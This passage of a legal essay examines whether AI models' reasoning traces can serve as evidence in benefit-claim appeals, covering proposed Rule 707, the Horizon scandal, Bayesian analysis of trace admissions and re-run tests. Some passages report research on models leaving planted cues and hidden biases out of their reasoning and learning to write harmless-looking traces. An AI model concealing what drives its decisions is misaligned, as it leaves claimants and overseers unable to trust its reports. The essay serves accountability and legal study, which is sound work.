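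The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. According to the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the original version applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. Such evidence would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, according to Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom*.

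Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

Many critics of proposed Rule 707 thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. A comment in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected that judges would have to adapt language written for human experts to models and algorithms. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In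 re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. Some commentators thought it was too early for any rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The redundancy objection is weak for traces. Rule 702 would apply if an expert relied on the trace, but an authority has little reason to call an expert if a records officer's testimony is enough. The Washington Legal Foundation's worry is more serious, because a rule that sets out how to admit evidence without an expert may encourage parties to try it.

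The committee's revised draft responds to several of these points. It covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines broadly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Its main provisions are these:

- The party offering the evidence must establish that it will help the judge or jury, that it is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that it reflects a reliable application of them to the case.
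- That party must ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof of reliability.
- The other side must receive reasonable notice.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

The draft note to the rule lists factors for judges to consider, including what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find the evidence unreliable, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

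Whether the rule covered a trace would depend on what a party wanted to prove with it. An authority would probably be offering something like an expert opinion if it used the trace to prove that the claimant lacked good cause, or to prove why the model refused the claim. A claimant would not be doing so by using the trace only to show that the model had produced a false sentence about the file.

The authority might then offer the trace itself as the explanation that the draft note requires. That would be circular, since the trace comes from the system whose reliability is in dispute. An error rate for the model's decisions would not show whether its traces are accurate, because a model could decide 95% of claims correctly and still explain many of its decisions wrongly. The authority would need separate studies of the traces.

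On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to release the revised draft for public comment. It chose to consult technical and legal experts at its autumn meeting, and Lexvisio reports that it scheduled a mini-conference for 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, writes in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the event's purpose is to decide whether the AI and deepfake drafts are necessary and how to make them workable.

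The project looks unlikely to succeed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort to write rules for AI, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Bloomberg Law had calculated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Federal judges will therefore have to handle the first disputes about traces under the existing rules.

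### The English presumption and Horizon

English law once required the party relying on computer evidence to prove that it was reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), a statement in a computer-produced document was admissible to prove a fact only if that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document.

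The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) recounts that the Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, Parliament did so in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly. The ministry paraphrases this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If the other side can show that the software may not have been working, the burden shifts back to the party relying on the evidence.

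The Post Office prosecutions showed how hard that can be. The Post Office's Horizon accounting system recorded shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence (Mayer Brown, 2025). The software was faulty, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed convictions from that period by statute.

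Subpostmasters could see that their accounts were wrong but not why. Fujitsu, the supplier, kept a log of known errors and could change branch data remotely. The organisations with the most to lose from disclosure therefore held the evidence that might have rebutted the presumption. A benefit claimant who suspects that a trace is incomplete would face the same difficulty.

In January 2025 the ministry issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The ministry proposed to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. A trace would fall within the proposed scope. The call closed in April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of responses "in due course".

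Peers tried to abolish the presumption through an amendment in March 2026. In the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot said the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He also described a letter from her setting out stricter approaches abroad, such as France's requirement that digital evidence be shown to be reliable and unaltered. Lord Beamish complained that the government had put the consultation in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could challenge a computer's output without proper access to the system, a question that applies equally to traces. The sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, then withdrew the amendment.

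The ministry prefers a much narrower change than abolition. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved amendments meant to improve compliance with existing hearsay law, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the hearsay part of the rules unchanged.

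This review also covers only criminal cases. Lord Arbuthnot asked the minister to look at the civil rules too, because a similar presumption applies there. Civil courts already admit hearsay, and under the Civil Evidence Act 1995 an officer can certify that a document belongs to a public authority's records. A stored trace would therefore be easy to admit as evidence.

Neither section 69 nor the presumption deals with the main weakness of a trace, which is that it can be false even when the computer worked properly. A language model that overlooks a doctor's note has usually not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because the program did the calculations it was built to do. Under section 69, an authority might have proved that the computer was working and then relied on a false sentence in the trace. The presumption supports inferring that the stored text is what the model produced, but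 a court that used it to infer that the text was true would be making a mistake similar to the one in the Horizon cases.

### Tribunals and weight

Most people who lose a benefit claim go to a tribunal or hearing officer, where disputes about admissibility are rare. The British tribunal that hears benefit appeals can consider evidence that a civil court would exclude. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal is not bound by the rules of evidence, and American social security hearings can accept evidence that would be inadmissible in court. The parties instead argue about weight, meaning how much a piece of admitted evidence proves.

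In *Richardson v Perales* (1971), a man who claimed disability benefits for a back injury lost largely because of written reports by doctors who did not testify. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the reports could support the refusal even though they were hearsay, partly because the claimant could have summoned the doctors for cross-examination but had not.

That safeguard works less well for a model. A claimant can summon the official who signed the letter, but that official may know nothing about how the model produced the trace. The nearest substitute is a chance to test the model itself, like the one *Banks* required for the samples. A tribunal that gave a trace much weight without offering such a test would be extending *Perales* considerably.

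Loose evidence rules help claimants, who often have no lawyer. A claimant can give a tribunal the page headed "model reasoning" and point to the mistake, without needing a certificate or an expert. But an authority can submit the same page as easily, and no judge will have tested its reliability first.

### The page headed "model reasoning"

In the invented case, the tribunal might first ask where the page came from. If the authority admits that the page is the supplier's summary, the fifth premise is false, although the claimant can still use the page as a lead. The authority might then ask the supplier for the raw trace and receive it with a hash that the supplier recorded on the day of the refusal. The tribunal could then be fairly confident that the text is genuine.

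The supplier's usage log, however, shows two calls on this claim, eleven minutes apart, and the authority has a trace for only one. The missing run may have crashed, or it may have ended in a grant. To settle the matter, the authority would need the other output, or at least a technical record from the supplier showing that the run failed, rather than just an assurance that its own log is complete.

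The sentence about medical evidence is false whatever happened in the missing run, so the claimant needs to show only that the trace is genuine. The authority would need to show much more to rely on the point about adjustments. The model was given only the file, so at best the trace shows that the file contained no request for lighter duties or shorter hours. The claimant may have asked the employer in person, or in an email that nobody sent to the authority.

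## How much a trace can prove, and for which side

If the tribunal in the invented case declines to treat the trace as the authority's reasons, it can still use the trace as evidence. The trace's value then depends on what each side wants to prove. A claimant might use it to show that the model overlooked a document, applied the wrong legal test or relied on a forbidden factor such as nationality, and an authority might use it to show that no forbidden factor played a part.

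An overlooked document is the easiest of these to prove, because the doctor's note contradicts the trace. The authority would find it harder to prove that the model took the note into account, even if the trace had mentioned it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI models listed the evidence for and against factual claims and then gave a verdict, which could be that the evidence conflicted. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33 claims where the evidence did conflict, and in 23 of those cases its own list included evidence against its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same in 18 of 27 cases. A mention of the doctor's note would therefore show that the note reached the model, but not that the model gave it any weight.

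A lawyer can also spot a wrong legal test by comparing the trace with the statute. Suppose the correct test is whether a reasonable person would have resigned, but the test in the trace is whether the claimant has proved that it was impossible to carry on working. The claimant may still have to show that the error affected the answer, which an expert could test by editing the trace. If the correct test appears in the decision letter, the claimant also needs evidence that the official simply adopted the model's conclusion.

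The use of a forbidden factor is harder to prove because the file usually contains nothing that contradicts the trace. The tribunal has to consider how often traces mention such factors, both when they affect the decision and when they don't.

### Admissions and silence

Suppose 10% of an authority's refusals were due to nationality, meaning the model would otherwise have granted those claims. Suppose also that the trace shows this in 25% of those cases and wrongly suggests it in 1% of the others. The 25% is roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned planted cues, and the other two figures are assumptions. The 10% would hold if an authority refused 40 of every 100 claims from foreign nationals, four of them only because of nationality.

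Among 1,000 refusals, the numbers would be:

| | Admission in trace | No admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality decided the claim | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Nationality did not decide it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 34 | 966 | 1,000 |

Nationality decided 25 of the 34 refusals with an admission, so an admission raises the chance that nationality decided the refusal from 10% to about 74% (25 ÷ 34). Nationality also decided 75 of the 966 refusals without an admission, so the absence of one lowers that chance only to about 7.8% (75 ÷ 966).

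In general, let p be the chance before anyone reads the trace, a the rate of true admissions and f the rate of false ones. Then

chance after an admission = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)f]

chance after silence = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | After an admission | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7.8% |
| Starting chance of 2% | 34% | 1.5% |
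| Starting chance of 30% | 91% | 24.5% |
| True admissions in 39% of cases, as with DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 6.4% |
| True admissions in 5% of cases | 36% | 9.6% |
| False admissions in 5% of cases | 36% | 8.1% |
| False admissions in 10% of cases | 22% | 8.5% |

In every row, a trace's silence about a factor is weak evidence that the factor didn't matter. For silence to lower the chance that it mattered from 10% to 1%, admissions would have to appear in 91% of the cases where it did. The strength of an admission as evidence varies much more and depends heavily on the rate of false admissions, the least certain of the three figures.

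American evidence law treats silence similarly. A party can use a gap in a record to prove that something did not happen, but the official notes in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) base this on the record omitting something it would ordinarily mention. If traces mention nationality in only a quarter of the cases where it mattered, a trace that omits it gives an authority only weak evidence that nationality didn't matter.

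### What counts as an admission

A factor may appear in a trace only because the model set it aside or repeated a detail from the application. Grok 4.1 Fast, the most open model that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, set such details aside in loan cases. But in university cases it sometimes treated an applicant's background as an advantage that "adds diversity value", which is an admission however it is interpreted.

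Counting every mention of nationality as an admission would make the evidence almost useless for a model like this. If the model mentioned nationality equally often whether or not nationality mattered, a mention would not change the 10% chance that it did.

A model may also explore a bad argument and reject it, since training encourages it to backtrack. It might write that a recent immigrant probably misunderstood the employer's rules, then note that nothing in the file supports this. A claimant who quoted only the first statement would mislead the tribunal, so the tribunal needs the whole raw trace. The written rejection does not prove that the idea had no effect, but it makes the passage much weaker evidence than an argument the model carried through to its conclusion.

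Laboratory rates also may not hold for real files. The 25% comes from multiple-choice questions with planted hints, and Gema and colleagues found less disclosure when a cue came through a software tool. They also used a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect answers that a cue had shaped. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the trace as well as the answer improved its score by 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. For an older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, the trace improved the score in both settings, by 0.020 to 0.027.

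For a factor buried in a claim file, the rate of true admissions could well be closer to 5% than 25%. If it were 5% and false admissions stayed at 1%, an admission would raise the chance to 36%. That would justify further investigation but would not prove discrimination by itself.

### Admissions by a party

The phrase "admissions against interest", which lawyers sometimes use, conflates two American rules. The first lets a party use an opponent's statement against that opponent. According to the official notes, this rule comes from the adversary system and requires no guarantee that the statement is trustworthy. The statement need not have been damaging when the opponent made it.

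The second rule covers a statement by someone who is unavailable to testify, and it does require the statement to have been against that person's interest. The rule is based on the assumption that people do not make damaging statements about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

The first rule fits traces fairly well. According to the notes, a party's books and records can be used against it even if it never meant outsiders to see them. A claimant could argue that a stored trace is such a record. The authority could not use this rule to introduce its own trace in its favour. The calculation above also favours the claimant's use of a trace, but it depends on how often traces contain true and false admissions, whereas the rule is based on each party's responsibility for its own statements.

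The reasoning behind the second rule does not apply to a model. An official who wrote "refused because of nationality" would risk dismissal, so a court has reason to believe the note. A model runs no such risk, so the same sentence in its trace is persuasive only if the model rarely writes such sentences when nationality made no difference, and somebody has to measure how often it does.

### Re-running the decision

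In a re-run test, an expert runs the same model on the same file many times, then changes one fact and runs it again. The test does not rely on the model's account of itself. It resembles the law's ordinary test of causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employees dismissed for being gay or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the causation test directs judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

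In the invented case, the expert could run the file 100 times with the doctor's note and 100 times without it. Suppose the model refuses 95 times with the note and 96 times without. The note had no detectable effect, either because the model missed it or because the adjustments ground was enough for a refusal. The trace contains a statement that there was no medical evidence, which suggests that the model missed the note. Another 100 runs with the note typed out and clearly labelled would show whether noticing it would have changed the result.

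Suppose the model refuses 60 times with the note and 95 times without it. The note clearly matters, and the claimant might well have won on another run. The trace would suggest that the claimant's refusal came from a run in which the model overlooked the note.

Repetition is necessary because a model can give different answers to the same question. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions from American appeals on which the judges had disagreed to each of three models 20 times, with the temperature, which controls random sampling, set to zero. Claude 3.5 still gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who compared conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. A reader who saw only one answer would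 therefore have had no sign that the result was unstable.

Some newer models are more consistent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models regraded the same answers to a Thai bar exam at temperature zero. On a measure of self-consistency where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.877. Written reasoning does not necessarily help. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested whether models could judge if contracts complied with an organisation's policies. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 75.5% on single runs and 66.6% when a model had to be right ten times in a row. Without the written steps, the figures were 76.1% and 69.1%.

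The number of runs needed depends on the question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that compare pairs of answers, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Comparing two refusal rates takes more. With n runs of each version and refusal rates of r₁ and r₂, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁) ÷ n + r₂(1 − r₂) ÷ n]

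With 100 runs of each version and refusal rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about 14 percentage points. The gap between 60 and 95 refusals is far too large to be due to chance, but an expert would probably miss a 4-point effect with this many runs. Having an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would take about 2,450 runs of each version.

Even a clear difference in refusal rates may not show why a particular claimant lost. Suppose the model refuses the claim 60 times in 100 with the claimant's real nationality and 40 times in 100 with another. Nationality accounts for at least 20 of the 60 refusals, or one in three. That may not be enough if the claimant has to prove that nationality was more likely than not the cause of this refusal. The claimant would have a stronger case if changing the nationality more than halved the refusals. In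 1991, Congress added a looser standard to American employment law, which requires only that a protected characteristic was a "motivating factor". A similar standard for benefit decisions would make the one-in-three result much more useful to the claimant.

### Keeping everything else the same

The expert needs the same model version, instructions and settings, and any material the system retrieved. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much that material can matter in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a written policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases. One request was for a refund on a computer game whose advertised co-operative mode had disappeared after an update. When the past cases were marked as denied, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six runs. When the researchers changed only those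 three decisions to approvals, it approved the request in all six.

Across 65 borderline requests, the same change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by about 42 percentage points when the past cases were near-copies of the request. In a separate run, the effect was 43 points with near-copies and 9 points with variants of a different request under the same policy. If a benefits system retrieves earlier decisions, an expert who re-runs only the claim file might get a different answer for reasons unrelated to the doctor's note. The record should include whatever the system retrieved when it made the decision.

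Changing a person's religion or nationality is harder than removing a note, because a new name may not fit the claimant's school, language or work history, and the model might react to the mismatch. Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to screen out changes that altered more than they intended, and it rejected 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

Researchers tested a method for detecting bias on biases they had planted themselves. They secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right every time. This is much better than relying on a model's admissions of bias, but because the method compares decisions across many files, it cannot prove that a bias decided one person's claim.

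A retired model is a more serious obstacle. Suppliers regularly withdraw old versions, and a newer model's behaviour is weak evidence of why its predecessor refused a claim. An authority can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but for a commercial one it would need a contract that guarantees access until the time for appeals has passed. Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, documenting each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The dossier would identify the model to test, but somebody would still have to preserve that model.

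The runs are cheap. Suppose a claim file has 20,000 words (roughly 27,000 tokens) and each trace has about 2,250 words (roughly 3,000 tokens). At illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, 200 runs would cost about $25, and the 4,900 runs needed to look for a 4-point effect would cost about $620. The expert's time would cost far more, so the authority has good reason to build the test into its system and offer it to anyone who appeals.

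It is less clear who could order a test. A tribunal hearing a merits appeal can usually avoid the issue by deciding the claim itself. The British benefits tribunal can order people to produce documents and answer questions, but that power may not cover a re-run, which creates new evidence. The tribunal could still invite the authority to run the test and draw its own conclusions from a refusal. An American court reviewing an agency's decision would be more likely to send the case back. The claimant has a better argument for a test in an ordinary federal lawsuit, where the rules on exchanging evidence let a party test an opponent's stored electronic data. However, the model may belong to a supplier outside the case.

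The parties should agree on the altered file and the number of runs before the test, whoever orders it, so that neither side can pick a favourable result.

### Traces written for the courtroom

Authorities will probably adapt once claimants use traces against them. The simplest step is to instruct the model not to mention nationality. Suppose this cuts true and false admissions by 90%, to 2.5% and 0.1% respectively. An admission would still raise the chance that nationality influenced the refusal from 10% to 74%, but only about 3 refusals in 1,000 would contain one, instead of 34. A trace without an admission would lower the chance only to 9.8%.

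Training could weaken the evidence further, because models can learn to write harmless-looking traces, as they did in Baker and colleagues' experiment. If training made true admissions as rare as false ones, even an admission would prove nothing.

An authority might also have the model end every trace with a statement that nationality played no part. If the statement appears whether or not it is true, a tribunal should give it no weight.

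Courts have ruled before on documents written with litigation in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway's trustees wanted to use an accident report by their train's engineer, who had since died. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the report because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railway. The appeals court had called it "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence also cite cases in which courts excluded a doctor's report on an injured person when the side that had commissioned it offered it, but admitted one when the other side offered it.

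If an authority's instructions ask the model for reasoning that will survive an appeal, a tribunal can give the trace less weight when the authority relies on it, without discounting an error that the claimant finds in it. The claimant would need to see those instructions. Routine records are normally more reliable because a clerk who makes the same entry every day has little reason to slant it, but an authority can instruct a model to slant its reasoning every time.

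An authority could make traces more useful by requiring the model to list every document in the file, with its date, before discussing the claim. If the lists were normally complete, a doctor's note missing from one would be good evidence that the model had overlooked it. Instructions to explain how each source affected the answer can also help, though not reliably. Gema and colleagues found that, for GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models, such an instruction reduced the unrecorded influence of cues that came through tools. The reduction for GLM 5.2 was 4.5 points.

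Tribunals can influence whether authorities change how their models decide or only what the traces show. If tribunals accept a trace that mentions no improper reason as proof of fairness, an authority gains twice by cleaning up its traces, since it removes damaging admissions and creates evidence in its own favour. If they ask for a re-run test instead, the authority gains much less, because cleaning up a trace does not by itself change how often the model refuses the claim.

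## How traces compare with officials' reasons and system audits

An authority could admit that nobody can certify a trace as faithful, and reply that nobody can certify an official's reasons either. People often misreport why they decided something, and courts accept their reasons anyway. Applied to traces, this parity argument has four premises:

1. Officials often give an inaccurate account of what moved them.
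2. The law accepts their reasons anyway.
3. Traces are no less faithful than officials' reasons.
4. The law should accept any account that is no less faithful than the accounts it already accepts.

Therefore the law should accept traces as reasons.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made a widely cited version of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), which discusses AI systems in general and predates models that write traces. They support a right to an explanation, but worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for an unshaven one, although no checker would give that as the reason. They also argue that most administrative decisions are structured like everyday ones, such as whether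 to buy a new or a used car, in which a person weighs a few considerations and can later name the decisive one in a few sentences. They think a machine's decision should be explained in the same form, and that describing its inner workings would seldom help.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The conclusion is doubtful even if AI and people are equally opaque, because someone who distrusts both could reasonably want better evidence from both.

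### What people know about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) provides the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean–moon" to make students think of Tide. Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect.

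In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that position had mattered. People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Deleting a description of a baby's messy crib from a passage of a novel did not detectably change the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

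Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Such explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An official who refused a claim partly because of the claimant's clumsy English might therefore sincerely cite the lack of medical evidence, since that is a plausible reason for refusal.

"Telling More Than We Can Know" is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. Nisbett and Wilson also questioned people seconds or minutes after the decision, and accepted that people might report their reasons more accurately if interrupted while deciding. A trace has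 an advantage in timing over a decision letter, because the model writes the trace before the answer.

Later critics have questioned what the experiments measured. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers of the stocking study confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might know how they compared the stockings without knowing that position had biased the comparison. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly distinguishes reporting information involved in one's thinking from having access to the processes responsible for that thinking. An official could accurately report thinking about the medical evidence without knowing why they had not looked harder for it.

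People's accounts of their own choices were more accurate in recent experiments. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. In one, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.86 when they repeated the study with new sets of choices, and 0.57 when people chose between films. Participants also described their own weights and methods more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring their reasons from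 their behaviour. Participants were much less accurate about whether they had used mental shortcuts.

These results are compatible with the stocking study. The nine features were easy to see, and each was a respectable reason to prefer a home, so Nisbett and Wilson's theory would also predict fairly accurate reports. Officials can therefore probably report more accurately whether a missing document influenced them than whether a claimant's accent did. The premise that they often misreport their reasons is most plausible for the factors that matter in a discrimination complaint.

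### Looking for a common test

No study appears to have put people and models through the same test of faithfulness, so nobody has shown that traces are no less faithful than officials' reasons. The word-pair experiment comes close to the hint test for models, but the scores are not comparable. Unlike a model, a student who has learned a word pair cannot answer again without it, so Nisbett and Wilson had to estimate how many students each pair had influenced:

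awareness ratio = students reporting an influence ÷ (target answers with the cue − target answers without it)

If 20 of 100 students name Tide after learning the word pair, and 10 of another 100 name it without learning the pair, then the pair influenced about 10 students. If five students report an influence, the ratio is 50%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words many more students reported an influence than the pair could have affected. A high ratio could therefore come largely from students who reported an influence that wasn't there.

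Scores for models also depend on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledged hints in 35.5% to 79.4% of cases, depending on the type of hint. For hints that tested whether models defer to somebody's opinion, the rate was 53.9% when a language model acted as judge and 97.3% by another automated count. Choosing a different figure could therefore make the models look better or worse in a comparison with the students.

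*Self-Interpretability* (2025) used a design much closer to that of Morris and colleagues. Its researchers trained models on example decisions that followed randomly chosen weights, without showing the models the weights. The models could then report the weights they had learned. Further training made their reports more accurate, even about weights the researchers had not instilled. This is encouraging, but the models described their general tendencies, whereas a trace is supposed to explain a single decision.

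Models' general descriptions of themselves can also be inaccurate. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers about habits such as refusing too much with 2,500 samples of their behaviour. The answers' average correlation with human ratings of that behaviour was 0.09, close to no relationship. The correlation was higher, at 0.40, for answers about wordiness.

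### Why the law accepts an official's reasons

Courts usually accept officials' stated reasons, on grounds that include respect for another branch of government and the principle that an authority must stand by what it told the claimant. The last premise of the parity argument rests on the mistaken assumption that courts accept these reasons because they are faithful enough. Suppose a neighbour who knows the official well correctly guesses that the official refused the claim because of the claimant's accent. The neighbour's account is more faithful than the refusal letter, but it isn't a statement of reasons, because the neighbour has no power to speak for the authority. A trace isn't a statement of reasons either until the authority adopts it. The parity argument therefore fails even if traces are as faithful as officials' reasons.

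An official can also answer for a reason after giving it. A manager can discipline an official who lied, or ask one who missed the doctor's note to reconsider, and some tribunals can question the official in person. American courts seldom allow such questioning, so this advantage is smaller there.

Giving a reason, even an invented one, may change how a person decides later. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person has picked, and many people then explain a choice they never made. In follow-up studies, people tended to stick with the option they had defended. A model that processes each claim separately retains nothing from the previous trace, so the reason it states for one decision doesn't affect the next.

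A hidden fault can also affect more people when it is in a model rather than an official. If a prejudice decides 4% of cases, an official who handles 500 claims a year harms 20 people and a model that handles 50,000 harms 2,000. But an expert can give the model the same file hundreds of times in a re-run test, while an official would remember the file. Caputo adds that correcting one of thousands of officials does little for the system, whereas correcting a shared model improves every later case. These differences are a good reason to check models by experiment instead of trusting their explanations as officials' explanations are trusted.

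### Deference to audit

Caputo proposes "deference to audit", which would make such checks the basis of judicial review in the United States. A court would ask whether the agency had tested its AI system properly, with independent verification. If so, the court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not simply by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

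Caputo rejects explanation as the main check because it invites post hoc rationalisation. A court that reviews an explanation learns that the agency can give a plausible account of the system's output, but not whether the system works. Caputo accepts that officials' explanations have the same weakness, but thinks the problem may be worse with AI.

The evidence for the audit would be in the Model and System Dossier. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, versions, monitoring and human review, the data behind it, its error rates for different groups, and attempts to make it fail. It would also name the officials responsible and state any limits the supplier had placed on disclosure. Traces would be a small part of the dossier, in which the agency would list any written rationales the system produces and their known limitations.

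Under Caputo's proposal, an update to the model could require a new procedure if it substantially alters the results, the factors behind them, the effects on different groups or the structure of the model. Suppose an update leaves the refusal rate at 40% but makes the model rely on medical evidence instead of work history. Claimants would need to send different documents, so the agency would have to update the Dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. This is less work than making a new regulation, though Caputo thinks a change that amounts to a new rule should go through the usual process for amending rules.

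Agencies' own audit units would do some of the checking, and outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would do more. Caputo expects the cost per decision to fall because one audit can cover many cases, but concedes that the proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as model complexity.

A claimant cannot learn from an audit why they lost. If an audit shows that a model decides 95% of claims correctly, 500 of every 10,000 decisions are still wrong, and the audit does not identify which ones. A judge impressed by the 95% figure may also be less inclined to believe that a particular claimant is among the 500.

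A more detailed audit would help. Suppose a tenth of the files contain handwritten medical notes, and the model decides only 80% of those correctly. Those 1,000 files account for 200 of the 500 errors. A claimant with a handwritten note could point to an error rate of 20%, compared with about 3% for everyone else. That is good evidence for looking at the file again, but it does not establish that the model misread that claimant's note.

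Caputo's presumption also covers only the technical components of a decision, so it should not protect a finding that the file contradicts. Caputo would give claimants individual explanations too, with citations checked against the record and causal claims tested on similar cases. These two features answer much of the objection, but relying on individual explanations brings back the need for them to be true, which deference to audits was supposed to reduce.

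### A structured decision record

Brandes proposes recording each decision in a fixed form that answers ten questions, including what material the decision rested on, who made it, which rule they applied and how, what the decision does not establish, and where the person affected can challenge it. The deciding authority would normally complete the record when it issues the decision. A model's output would count as part of the evidence, and the record would state separately who had adopted it. In the invented case, the official would have to say whether the point about adjustments was a ground for the refusal.

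Brandes separates four properties of such a record that people easily confuse:

- Conformance: the record has the right parts, and they agree with each other. Software can check this.
- Adequacy: the answers are specific enough to use. A record that gives "insufficient evidence" as the reason for every refusal may conform, but it takes a reader to notice that it is useless.
- Fidelity: the record is true. Checking this requires something outside the record, such as a log that the decision-maker did not write.
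- Merits: the decision was right. A good record can describe a bad decision.

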